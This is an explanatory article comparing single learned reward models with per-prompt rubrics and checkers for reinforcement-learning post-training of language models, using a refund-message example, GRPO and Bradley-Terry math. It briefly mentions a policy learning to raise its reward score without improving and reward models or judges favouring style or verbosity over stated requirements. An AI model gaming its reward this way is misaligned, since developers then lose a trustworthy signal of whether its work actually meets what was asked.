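# Per-prompt reward specifications and single learned reward models

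## The choice between one reward model and a specification for each prompt

Developers pretrain a large language model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) over an enormous body of writing, which produces a program that continues whatever text it receives. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the training that comes afterwards, gives an example. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, moves on to the governor of Florida, and then produces material on gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which has had the later training, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

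Reinforcement learning is part of that later training. The model writes answers, something scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. For mathematics or code, the score can come from a program that compares the result with a known one or runs tests. Most requests can't be checked this way, because a condolence letter, for example, has no correct version to compare against.

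Developers have two main ways to score a model's answers. They can train a single reward model on many comparisons in which a person or an AI picked the better of two answers, then use it to score answers to every prompt. Or they can use a per-prompt specification, which is a new list of criteria for each prompt, sometimes with small programs attached. Another language model usually writes the list, and a judge, a language model instructed to grade, scores every answer to that prompt against it.

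### The training loop

In Lambert's account the standard recipe, which OpenAI established with InstructGPT in 2022, has three stages. Developers first fine-tune the pretrained model on examples of questions with good answers, so that it replies to a question and does not merely continue it. They then build the scorer. Reinforcement learning comes last, and one step of it runs as follows:

1. The trainer draws a prompt from a training set.
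2. The policy, which is the language model under training, writes several answers to it. Each answer is a rollout.
3. The scorer gives each rollout a number, the reward.
4. An optimiser changes the policy's weights so that high-reward rollouts become more probable and low-reward ones less so.

The loop then repeats with new prompts and a slightly different policy. It gives the policy only a signal about which of its own attempts were better, not an ideal answer to copy. That signal covers the whole answer. Lambert describes the reward as "at best a proxy objective" for what people want, so the quality of the scorer limits what the loop can achieve.

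Take a small prompt: write a message of under 100 words to a customer named Dana, tell her that her refund is delayed, apologise once, and give the new date, 14 March. Answer A is:

> Hello Dana, your refund is delayed and will now reach your account on 14 March. I am sorry for the wait. You do not need to do anything. If the money has not arrived by then, you can reply to this message and I will look into it.

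Answer B is:

> Hi Dana! We're so sorry you're still waiting for your refund. Our team is working hard to get your money to you as soon as possible. Thank you so much for your patience.

A and B are both short enough. A does what the prompt asked. B apologises three times, leaves out the date and only hints at the delay, but it is warmer, and a hurried reader might prefer it.

To turn scores into an update, many developers use Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO samples a group of G answers to one prompt and gives each answer an "advantage", which is its reward compared with the rest of the group:

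$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here r is the reward and std is the standard deviation, which measures how far the group's rewards spread around their mean. Suppose a scorer gives A 0.9, B 0.3, and two middling answers, C and D, 0.7 and 0.5 (made-up scores). The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.22, so the advantages are roughly +1.34 for A, +0.45 for C, −0.45 for D and −1.34 for B. Every token of an answer gets that answer's advantage. The update pushes the policy towards A's wording and away from B's, while other terms in the algorithm limit how far the policy can move. If the scorer had rewarded warmth and swapped the scores of A and B, the same update would have pushed the policy towards B, which apologises three times and omits the date.

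Only score differences within the group affect the advantages, so adding 0.1 to all four scores changes nothing. If all four answers get the same score, high or low, the policy learns nothing from the prompt. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that for right-or-wrong rewards, the size of the update is √(k(G−k))/G when k of G answers are right. The update is largest for an even split and zero for a unanimous group, where the answers are all right or all wrong. On a set of 215,608 mathematics problems, they put the share of unanimous groups of eight at 44%. A scorer for open-ended work therefore has to distinguish between answers from the same policy, which are often similar.

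Dividing by the standard deviation is optional, and it can do harm when scores are graded. If the four answers had scored 0.63, 0.61, 0.59 and 0.57, the formula would give the same advantages as above, although the gaps are a tenth the size and may be noise in the judge. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, omit the division for this reason and multiply by a fixed 6 instead. Their rule gives A an advantage of +1.8 with the earlier scores and +0.18 with these. Their policy improved faster this way in a diagnostic run, though they tested only one pairing of policy and judge. Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, also omits the division.

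The formula works the same way wherever the scores come from. *DeepSeekMath* used a learned reward model to score 64 answers to each question. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sampled 16 answers and scored them using a judge with a rubric, a set of weighted criteria specific to the prompt. A developer can swap one scorer for the other without changing the rest of the loop.

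### Three choices inside the contrast

The choice between one reward model and a specification for each prompt combines three choices that developers can make separately.

A per-prompt specification puts its criteria in writing, whereas a learned reward model holds them in its weights. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, define a rubric by four properties: its criteria are explicit, they have a structure, they divide into independent units, and an evaluator can check each one reproducibly. The criterion "Gives 14 March as the new date" fits that definition. If a reward model scores response A above response B, it may be responding to the date, to A's plainness, or to something else that tended to go with the better answer in its training comparisons, and the score alone does not show which. A judge that gives a holistic score, with no rubric,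 has the same problem. Writing criteria down makes only part of the standard explicit, because the judge still has to interpret the words, for example when deciding whether "thank you for your patience" counts as an apology.

How widely criteria apply is a matter of degree, from all prompts to a single one. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) treats a constitution (a written set of general principles) and a per-prompt rubric as the same kind of object at different levels of conditioning. It writes the constitution as P(R), a distribution over possible criteria before anyone has seen a prompt, and the rubric as a draw from P(R|x), the distribution given prompt x. Criteria for a whole domain, such as customer service, fall in between. The notation is Bayesian, but the survey notes that many of the systems do no exact Bayesian updating,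 so the notation is most useful for sorting designs. A single reward model is hard to place in this scheme. It uses the same weights for every prompt, but it receives the prompt along with the answer and may have learned that refund notices need dates. It is global in the sense that nobody sets its criteria for Dana's message in particular.

The remaining choice is whether to train the scorer for the job or prompt a general-purpose model. A trained scorer absorbs whatever regularities its training data contain. *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends this complaint to trained judges that explain their judgments in words. It argues that the principles behind the explanations remain implicit in the weights, and that these judges can be brittle on unfamiliar material, much as ordinary reward models are. Prompting avoids the extra training but does not fully avoid the problem,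 because a general-purpose model already has preferences from earlier training.

The main designs compare as follows.

| Design | Where the criteria are | What they cover | Scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | In the weights | All prompts | Trained |
| Judge with no rubric | In the weights | All prompts | Prompted |
| Fixed generic rubric | In text | All prompts | Prompted |
| Constitution | In text | All prompts | Prompted, or trained on labels that follow the text |
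| Per-prompt rubric | In text | One prompt | Usually prompted |
| Generative reward model | In text that the model writes as it scores | Often one prompt and its answers | Trained |
| Open Rubric System | In text | General rules for all prompts, plus criteria for each pair of answers | Prompted |

The two methods in the headline contrast differ in all three columns, so a result favouring one does not show which column made the difference. Gunjal and colleagues come closer to isolating one. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy with the same judge model under several rewards, including a bare score from 1 to 10, a fixed list of generic criteria such as "response is concise", and rubrics of 7 to 20 items for each prompt. The fixed list did worse than the per-prompt rubrics, which they attribute to generic criteria missing the requirements and common mistakes specific to each prompt.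 They are probably right, but the model that wrote the per-prompt rubrics also saw a reference answer, while the generic list drew on none. In a separate test, rubrics written without a reference answer trained a weaker policy.

Generative reward models are the hardest to classify as either a single reward model or a per-prompt specification. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a 27-billion-parameter model that receives a prompt and its answers, writes principles for judging them, critiques each answer and then scores each from 1 to 10. Its criteria are readable and specific to the case, as in a per-prompt specification, but they come from a single trained model and can differ between runs on the same answers. The Open Rubric System of Jia and colleagues instead uses an unmodified judge, which follows a written "meta-rubric",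 a global guide to writing criteria, and produces new criteria for each pair of answers it compares.

### What counts as success for this prompt

In their May 2026 paper, Weng and colleagues call the underlying difficulty the "prompt-level reward specification problem". In their view, someone or something must first decide what counts as success for each prompt, so a stronger judge does not solve the problem. They divide that decision into three parts: which local requirements the answer should meet, which qualities require judging the answer as a whole, and which constraints a program can test exactly.

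Dana's message has all three. A checker, a small program, can count the words and look for "14 March". The local requirements, that the message state the delay clearly and apologise only once, need a reader, since a program that counts the word "sorry" would miss "we truly apologise". The question of whether the whole message would reassure an annoyed customer is harder to divide up. A single reward model combines all of these judgements into one number when it scores the message. Weng and colleagues propose to decide as much as possible before the policy writes anything, and to score every rollout, including A and B, against the same criteria. The developer can then read those criteria before training starts.

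Even their own reward is not fully specified in writing. Alongside the rubric and the checkers, it includes a holistic score from 0 to 10, because criteria that a judge scores one at a time can miss how the parts of an answer work together. They steadily reduce the weight of that score during training, to zero at step 800. They reason that rollouts become similar in overall quality, and that the specific criteria then distinguish them better.

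Jia and colleagues object to fixing the criteria in advance because, they argue, a static rubric can miss dimensions that turn out to matter in a given comparison. Suppose answer C meets every stated requirement but also promises Dana a £20 voucher that the company never authorised. If no criterion covers unauthorised promises, C ties with A on the rubric, and the reward does not discourage the policy from making them. A judge that writes criteria after comparing A with C could catch the voucher. But the standard would then change from pair to pair, and the developer could inspect only the general guide beforehand and the specific criteria afterwards. A single reward model might also catch the voucher if its training comparisons happened to penalise such promises, but the developer would have to test for that. The disagreement is about how much of what makes an answer successful people can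 foresee for a given kind of prompt. They can surely foresee a good deal for refund notices and much less for short stories.

The choice therefore depends on the developer's prompts and circumstances. The developer needs to know whether anyone can write down most of what would make an answer good before seeing one, and whether preference comparisons exist that cover these prompts and come from people or models who wanted what the eventual users want. It also matters how strongly training will optimize the score, since a policy can learn to raise it without improving, and whether the scorer would give the same answer the same score if it were scored again or reworded. Other considerations are who besides the developer needs to see the criteria behind the reward, and which values must survive training even though no prompt mentions them, such as not promising vouchers the company will not honour.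 The choice also depends on whether the budget goes further on annotators at the start or on a judge that must read every rollout throughout training.

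## Training one reward model from preference comparisons

Training a single reward model turns thousands or millions of choices between answers into a function that can give any answer a number. The procedure has five steps:

1. Developers collect prompts and sample two or more answers to each.
2. People, or another language model, pick the better answer.
3. Developers take a language model and replace its output layer, which gives a probability for every possible next token, with one that gives a single number. As Lambert describes it, this new layer usually works from the model's internal state at the last token, after the whole prompt and answer have gone in.
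4. Training adjusts the weights until chosen answers tend to get higher numbers than rejected ones. One pass over the data is normal, because more passes tend to overfit.
5. Developers freeze the model and use it to score rollouts for every prompt.

For OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), about 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine gives 36 pairs. The pairs from one ranking overlap heavily, and shuffling them into one dataset made the reward model overfit within one pass, so the team processed each ranking's pairs together. The reward model had 6 billion parameters even when the policy had 175 billion, partly because training a larger one could be unstable. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so the training loss had to allow for disagreement.

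### From choices to scores

The usual loss comes from a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a positive strength p and sets the chance that item i beats item j at p_i/(p_i + p_j). Writing each strength as e^r, where r can be any number, and dividing top and bottom by e^{r_i} gives

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j)$$

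where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The reward model supplies the scores, written r_θ(x, y) for prompt x, answer y and weights θ. Training looks for the weights that make the raters' actual choices most probable, which is the same as minimising the average of

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - r_\theta(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

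Suppose the model currently scores the two refund messages to Dana at 1.2 for A, which gives the date, and 0.4 for B, which is warm but omits the date. The gap is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model predicts that a rater will prefer A 69% of the time. The loss is 0.37 if the rater picks A and 1.17 if the rater picks B.

Each choice also changes the gap, with a weight equal to one minus the probability the model gave that choice. A vote for A widens the gap with weight 0.31, and a vote for B narrows it with weight 0.69. If 69% of raters pick A, these changes cancel and the gap stays at 0.8. The gap therefore depends on how often raters prefer A and doesn't directly measure how much better A is. A trivial flaw that everyone notices can produce a larger gap than a serious error that most raters miss.

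### A separate zero for every prompt

Adding 5 to both scores gives 6.2 and 5.4. The gap is still 0.8, so the prediction is still 69% and the loss does not change. Since raters only compare answers to the same prompt, the added number can also differ from prompt to prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) proves that r(x, y) and r(x, y) + c(x) give identical preference probabilities for any function c of the prompt. A developer could add 5 to the score of every refund message and subtract 3 from the score of every condolence letter, and the model would fit its training data equally well. So if A scores 1.2 and a condolence letter scores 0.9, we can't tell from the scores which is the better response to its own prompt.

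A trained model produces a particular offset for each prompt, and differences between prompts can make up much of the score. *Poolwise* (2026) reports that these differences account for 45% to 60% of the reward for three Skywork AI models on a set of 1,038 rated answers. Part of that share may reflect real differences in answer quality, since some prompts are easier to answer well, but the training comparisons cannot confirm this.

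The per-prompt offset doesn't affect GRPO, because subtracting the group's mean score removes it. It does cause problems when a developer uses raw scores across prompts, for example by keeping every answer that scores above 2 as training data. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) argues that relative scores give no trusted threshold for accepting an answer. Its alternative predicts a probability for each of several ratings, and uses labels of "good", "normal" and "bad" to tie the ratings to absolute quality. OpenAI shifted InstructGPT's rewards so that human-written answers averaged zero, but a single shift cannot remove offsets that vary by prompt. Rubric scores are not automatically comparable across prompts either, because one prompt's criteria may be harder to meet than another's.

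### What the choices leave out

A vote for A does not record whether the date, the single apology or the plain tone decided it. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) bases its account of reward-model failure on this missing information. It treats an ideal judgement as a list of qualities, each with a weight that suits the case. The Bradley-Terry loss uses only which answer won, so the model has to infer the weights from patterns across many comparisons. If most of the better answers in a dataset are detailed or polite, the model may learn to value detail and politeness more on all prompts, including those where they do not matter. In mathematics, it may reward a detailed solution instead of a correct one, because detail is easier to detect.

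Dana's message shows how this could go wrong. Suppose the warmer reply was also the more complete one in most of the customer-service comparisons. The model can predict those votes well by rewarding warmth, but it would then give B credit for three apologies when the prompt specified one.

A bias toward surface features is easy to find in Bradley-Terry reward models. On a test that varies the style of good and bad answers, an earlier 27-billion-parameter Skywork model picked the better answer only 42% of the time in the hardest condition, which is worse than guessing. Wang and colleagues, who are arguing for a rival design, go too far in concluding that Bradley-Terry models suit only qualities that matter in every context and show on the surface.

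### When no set of scores fits

Even a perfectly trained model may be unable to reproduce the raters' choices. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, starts from the observation that raters notice some differences more readily than others. In Xing's model, the log odds of a choice (the logarithm of the chance of picking one answer divided by the chance of picking the other) are

$$\ell_{ij} = \eta_{ij} + \beta_{ij}\,(R^*_i - R^*_j)$$

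Here R* is the value the rater would assign after considering everything relevant, β measures how much attention the difference gets, and η is a default bias, such as a liking for a familiar format. A near-even vote can mean that two answers are about equally good, or that one has a serious fault few raters noticed. We cannot distinguish these cases using the votes alone, even if we collect more votes of the same kind.

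In the Bradley-Terry model, the log odds are score differences, so they must sum to zero around any closed loop of comparisons: (X − Y) + (Y − Z) + (Z − X) = 0. Xing proves that a set of scores can reproduce the votes exactly if and only if the log odds sum to zero around every loop. This condition holds if β is the same for all pairs and there is no default pull, in which case attention only rescales the scores. It generally doesn't hold if β varies from pair to pair.

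Xing gives an example with three answers to one prompt, X, Y and Z, whose true values are 2, 1 and 0. Raters choose X over Y 60% of the time, X over Z 60% and Y over Z 88%, perhaps because Z's faults are obvious next to Y while X's advantage is hard to see. The majority picks the better answer in every pair. But the log odds around the loop from X to Y to Z and back sum to 0.4 + 2.0 − 0.4 = 2.0 rather than zero, so no three scores can match these percentages. The closest fit is about 0.98 for X, 1.11 for Y and 0 for Z. Y scores highest because raters choose it over Z so often, and a policy trained on these scores would learn to favor Y over X.

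How often this happens with real reward models is unclear. Xing tested the loop condition on 15,001 votes across 74 pairs of language models from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. The part of the log odds that no scores could represent was 4.2%, while sampling noise alone would produce 2.5% on average. The excess is statistically significant, though it weakens when ties count as half a win for each side. The best set of scores lost only 0.0034 bits of information per comparison. The test also scored whole language models, pooling votes over many prompts and voters, and pooling can itself create inconsistent loops.

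A reward can pass the loop test and still be wrong. Suppose β is the same for every pair, but raters also favour the longer answer in proportion to the difference in length. This length bias is a difference between two numbers, one for each answer, so the loops still sum to zero and the reward model fits the biased preferences exactly. A rubric total is also a single score and could not reproduce inconsistent votes either, but its purpose is to apply stated criteria, so a mismatch with the votes is not necessarily an error.

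### One set of weights, many standards

A single reward model can still, in principle, learn to apply different standards to different prompts, because it reads the prompt. For example, it could learn to reward brevity in a refund notice and detail in a tutorial.

Some evidence suggests that these models do use the prompt. In *Poolwise*, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B scored answers 3.16 higher with their own prompts than with random ones. This margin fell to 0.51 without the formatting marker that closes the answer, probably because the output layer was trained to compute the score from that position. A small formatting mistake could therefore remove most of the model's sensitivity to the prompt without causing a visible error.

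By contrast, *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) found that on reasoning tasks, deleting the question generally changed the scores less than cutting other parts of the input. This suggests that the models mostly scored whether the solution was internally consistent. The two findings are compatible. Deleting the question removes little information because a worked solution often reveals the problem it solves, whereas a random prompt contradicts the answer. But nothing in message B reveals that Dana's prompt asked for a date and only one apology. The model has to use the prompt itself to check requirements like these, and neither test shows how reliably it does.

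One earlier design built the dependence on the prompt into its structure. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, introduced ArmoRM, which predicts 19 separate ratings for each answer, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. It learns these from absolute ratings, which preserve information that a bare choice discards: ratings of 5 against 1 and of 3 against 2 produce the same vote. A small second network, the gating network, sees only the prompt and sets the weights:

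$$R(x, y) = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\, r'_i(x, y), \qquad r'_i = r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbose}}$$

The weights g_i(x) are non-negative and sum to one. Most of the weight can go to safety for a prompt likely to draw a dangerous answer, and to correctness for a mathematics question. The formula includes the subtraction because most of the ratings rose with verbosity. The team chose each λ so that the adjusted rating had no correlation with verbosity over a reference dataset. This removes the bias on average, but not necessarily on every prompt.

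ArmoRM can change how much each quality counts for a prompt, but it cannot add a new one. None of its 19 ratings measures whether an answer gives 14 March as the new date, so that requirement can affect the score only indirectly, through correctness or helpfulness. Its raw scores are also on a different scale from those of other models. *reward-lens* (2026) found score gaps between paired answers of 0.02 to 0.10 for ArmoRM and 4 to 10 for an earlier Skywork model. Much of the difference probably comes from a multiplier in ArmoRM's training loss that started at 100 and is not applied to the final score.

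### Better comparisons for the same loss

More recent progress has come largely from the data. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) kept the plain Bradley-Terry loss and a single output, and focused on choosing the comparisons. They gathered 40 million public preference pairs and kept 26 million.

The team worked in two stages. In the first, human annotators checked a relatively small set of pairs under a strict protocol. They used a search engine for factual claims and a language model to run code, but always made the final judgement themselves. The team then trained a reward model, found the human-checked pairs it got wrong, and searched the unchecked pool for similar ones. Language models labelled those pairs, with human-labelled examples in the prompt. Eight rounds of this produced about a million pairs. In the second stage, which needed no further human work, the team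 used the first-stage reward models to filter the remaining millions of pairs, and sent a pair back to the language models when its existing label disagreed with the best reward model's prediction.

In a test on an early version of the data, adding 12 million uncurated preference pairs did not improve on the starting model. About 290,000 curated pairs were enough to beat the previous best open reward model, which was far larger. The resulting models were also much less likely to misjudge a response because of its style.

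In the most informative comparison, labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and two answers raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when annotators also had a written description of the task and guidelines for judging that particular pair, and 3.2 points when they had the full protocol and its tools. Xing's account would predict this, since guidelines and tools direct attention to differences that a hurried rater would miss.

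Those guidelines are close to a per-prompt specification. A language model drafted criteria for each pair of answers, and in the human-checked set, people corrected the criteria before deciding which answer was better. The reward model then trained only on the answers and the verdicts. Whatever it learned from the criteria is therefore in its weights, and it has no written criteria to apply when it scores a new rollout.

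## Writing and scoring a specification for each prompt

Unlike the Skywork reward models, a per-prompt specification keeps its written criteria for scoring. Making and using one takes four steps:

1. A person or a language model writes criteria for the prompt.
2. The same writer, or a formula, gives each criterion a weight.
3. Developers replace the judge with a program wherever code can test a requirement exactly.
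4. During training, the judge and the programs check each rollout, and a formula turns their verdicts into a reward.

Most designs finish the first three steps before training starts.

### Where the criteria come from

Experts are the most trusted source of criteria, but also the scarcest. OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025 to test how well models answer health questions, and physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for its 5,000 conversations. Researchers use it as a standard for judging automatically generated rubrics. *Rubricon* (2026), for example, scores the same answers with generated rubrics and with the physicians' weighted ones, and reports how well the two rankings agree.

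A model can write the rubric from a reference answer instead of relying on an expert. Gunjal and colleagues had an OpenAI model write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts, using a reference answer for each. In a smaller test on HealthBench prompts, policies trained on rubrics written this way did about as well as policies trained on physicians' rubrics. Jia and colleagues object that the model may mistake features of one good answer for requirements, and they think reference answers suit fields with strong norms better than open-ended writing. If the reference message to Dana mentioned a bank holiday, for example, the model might add a criterion requiring an explanation that the prompt didn't call for.

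Weng and colleagues write each specification from the prompt alone. A small model classifies the task, and GPT-5 then writes weighted criteria from a template adapted to that type of task. The template favours criteria that distinguish between answers even when all of them are broadly acceptable. This method is the easiest to extend to new prompts, but GPT-5 has to predict what the policy will get wrong without seeing its answers.

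*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) replaces some of that guessing with sample answers. In its candidate-based method, four models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters answer the instruction, so the answers vary in quality. A 72-billion-parameter model then writes yes/no questions covering the ways these answers could fail and gives each question an importance weight from 0 to 100. A weak model would probably leave out Dana's date, so the list would include a question about it.

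The team compared these checklists with ones the large model extracted directly from the instruction. In a manual check of 50 instructions, they preferred the candidate-based checklist 56% of the time and the direct one 38%. The biggest difference was in whether each question tested only one thing, where the scores were 90 and 68. GPT-4o, judging 500 instructions blind, also preferred the candidate-based checklists, by 51.2% to 40.6%. However, it rated the direct ones as more comprehensive, while the manual check found the opposite, so it is unclear whether sample answers widen coverage.

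The team also added one criterion to every checklist, that the answer must address the request directly and suit its context. In early experiments without it, policies sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer.

### What a usable criterion looks like

The judge often gets one criterion at a time, so each has to make sense on its own. For example, "Gives 14 March as the new date" works, but "Gives the correct date" doesn't, because it doesn't state which date is correct.

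Each criterion should also be atomic, meaning that it tests one thing. Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, measured the effect of breaking this rule in HealthBench Professional, a later benchmark with 1,135 physician-written criteria. Some of these criteria award their points for "at least one of" or "all of" several things. Dixit and Hosseini split each of these into separate items that shared its points, then had the same judge regrade the same answers. On the affected conversations, splitting the "at least one of" criteria lowered scores by 8 to 16 points, and splitting the "all of" criteria raised them by 19.

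The ranking of six models did not change. But that ranking averages over hundreds of conversations, whereas GRPO compares answers to a single prompt, so one bundled criterion can decide their order. Splitting a bundled criterion isn't always right either, because the physician may have meant "at least one of."

A rubric also needs criteria for faults, which Gunjal and colleagues call pitfalls. They phrase these positively, as in "avoids misinformation", so an answer earns points for avoiding the fault. HealthBench Professional instead subtracts points for committing it. Apart from scale, the choice makes no difference to GRPO, because the two scores differ by the same constant for every answer. It matters only if the scorer raises negative totals to zero, which makes the worst answers tie.

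Here is a small rubric for Dana's message, with the labels and weights that Gunjal and colleagues use.

| Criterion | Label | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells Dana that her refund has not arrived | Essential | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Gives 14 March as the new date | Important | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Thanks Dana for her patience | Optional | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Avoids promising compensation | Pitfall | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |

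It looks reasonable, but it has faults that become clear once it has to score answers.

### Exact requirements as programs

Judges make mistakes on requirements that code can test perfectly. *RubricEval* (2026), which tests judges on individual criteria, reports that all four of its judges struggled with format requirements. GPT-4o was right only 61.3% of the time on criteria about order or sequence.

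Weng and colleagues build their checkers from the prompt, separately from the rubric. A language model first extracts the hard constraints into a restricted structured form, then compiles them into code. It does this only for surface requirements such as length, counts, format, and required or forbidden strings. Dana's message has two checkers, one for length and one for the string "14 March". The string checker would wrongly reject "March 14" and wrongly accept "we can't promise 14 March".

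The checklist team uses programs more cautiously. Its language model writes one only when it is highly confident that code can verify the item. The program returns 0 or 100, and the team averages this with the judge's score. If an answer breaks a word limit and the program returns 0, but the judge gives 90, the item still scores 45 out of 100.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a tag on each criterion to determine whether a judge or a program scores it. They work on tasks that combine images and text, such as reading a chart. If the criterion needs interpretation, a judge scores it 0, 0.5 or 1. If it has a definite target, a language model extracts the relevant value from the answer and a program compares it with the target. For Dana's message, the model could extract the date in whatever form it appears, and the program would compare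 it with 14 March.

The extracting model does not receive the target, because it might copy the correct date from it when the message contains no date. Neither path includes the image, so the scoring model cannot use it to work out an answer that the policy failed to give. The method also rules out criteria that treat a judgement as an extracted value, such as having the model decide whether a message is reassuring and then using code to check that it returned "true". Extraction can still go wrong, so a date check of this kind is less certain than a word count.

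### From verdicts to a reward

Gunjal and colleagues test two ways of producing the final number. The first is a weighted average:

$$r(x, y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, c_j(x, y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Here w_j is the weight of criterion j, and c_j is 1 if answer y to prompt x meets it and 0 otherwise. Weng and colleagues also allow 0.5 for a criterion that the answer partly meets. The weights in Dana's rubric add up to 2.9, so the scores are

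$$r_A = \frac{1.0 + 0.7 + 0.9}{2.9} = \frac{2.6}{2.9} \approx 0.90, \qquad r_B = \frac{1.0 + 0.3 + 0.9}{2.9} = \frac{2.2}{2.9} \approx 0.76$$

A scores higher, but B still gets 0.76 without including the fact Dana most needs. B gets 1.9 of its 2.2 points from the two criteria that A also meets, and 0.9 of those points are for not promising compensation, which B had little reason to promise.

The second way is to show the judge the whole rubric and have it give one mark:

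$$r(x, y) = f_\phi\big(x, y, \{d_j\}_{j=1}^{k}\big)$$

where f_φ is the judge and each d_j is a criterion with its label. The judge gives a mark from 1 to 10, which the developer rescales to run from 0 to 1. Nobody has to pick numerical weights, and the judge can decide that thanking Dana counts for little if the message leaves out the date. This version did better overall in their training runs. But the developer can no longer see how much each criterion contributed, and the judge may not treat the essential criteria as essential. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, describe a judge that noted an answer's failure to meet a must-have requirement and then preferred it anyway for its better explanation.

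Weng and colleagues combine their rubric, checker and holistic scores as follows:

$$R = \frac{s_r + s_c + \alpha s_g}{2 + \alpha}$$

Here s_r is the rubric score, s_c the share of checkers passed and s_g the holistic score, all between 0 and 1, and α is the weight of s_g. If the prompt has no checkers, s_c drops out and the denominator becomes 1 + α. With α = 0 and the two checkers for Dana's message, A gets (0.90 + 1)/2 = 0.95 and B gets (0.76 + 0.5)/2 = 0.63. The gap between them grows from 0.14 to 0.32, partly because the date now counts twice, once in the rubric and once in a checker.

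In any weighted average, enough minor successes can make up for a serious failure. Yu and colleagues prevent this by setting the whole reward to zero if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. If the date were essential, B would get a reward of zero. But this rule makes a judge's error on an essential criterion much more harmful, and a group in which every rollout fails gives no training signal.

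### Setting the weights

A and B differ only on the second and third criteria, so the gap between their scores is the date's weight minus the thanks' weight, divided by the total weight. Small changes to the weights can remove or reverse this gap.

| Weights | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| All equal | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Date raised from 0.7 to 2.0 | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| Thanks raised from 0.3 to 1.0 | 0.72 | 0.81 |

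Many systems weight all criteria equally, which here would give the policy no reason to prefer A. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) has a language model compare criteria two at a time, revises comparisons that contradict one another, and derives weights from the results. These weights improved accuracy at picking the preferred answer by up to 5.79% over equal weights. The number of comparisons grows from 45 for ten criteria to 190 for twenty.

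Criteria can also overlap. "Gives the new date" and "tells Dana what to expect next" would usually pass or fail together, so an answer with the date would earn credit twice for much the same thing. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, estimate how strongly the criteria's verdicts correlate and choose weights that correct for it. With GPT-4o as the judge, this gave 73.3% accuracy on JudgeBench, a set of difficult answer pairs in areas such as reasoning and coding, compared with 70.0% for equal weights and 72.4% for weights chosen by a language model. They used only 350 pairs, so the 0.9-point difference between the two best results amounts to about three pairs. They also found a similar gain on 10,200 human preferences, which is better evidence.

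All of these weights stay fixed while the policy changes. Once every rollout gives the date, that criterion no longer separates them. POW3R, which Tyagi and colleagues introduced in 2026, therefore gives more weight to criteria on which the current rollouts differ. *RuACT* (2026) tests a version of the idea that multiplies each weight by

$$a_j = 1 + 4\eta\, p_j(1 - p_j), \qquad \eta = 0.5$$

where p_j is the share of rollouts in the group that meet criterion j. The multiplier is 1.5 when half of them do and 1 when all or none do. If A and B were the whole group, the date's weight would rise to 1.05 and the thanks' weight to 0.45. A weighted average would then give 0.87 and 0.69, which widens the gap from 0.14 to 0.18. But the formula boosts the trivial criterion by the same proportion as the important one, because it measures only disagreement.

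*MetaRubric* (2026) instead shifts weight towards criteria that the policy keeps failing. One prompt's criterion yields too few failures to adjust its weight reliably, so the method pools criteria of the same severity and role across prompts. It measures failures in a grading pass separate from the training reward, and limits how much the weights can change to preserve the rubric's priorities. If every rollout fails a criterion, *RuACT*'s formula leaves its weight unchanged, but *MetaRubric* can raise it. The higher weight has no effect until a rollout meets the criterion, and that rollout then gets a larger reward.

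Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, replace the weighted average with a method from educational testing. They treat criteria like exam questions, each with a difficulty b_j and a discrimination a_j, which measures how sharply it separates good answers from poor ones. The chance that an answer of quality z meets criterion j is

$$P_j(z) = \Phi\big(a_j(z - b_j)\big)$$

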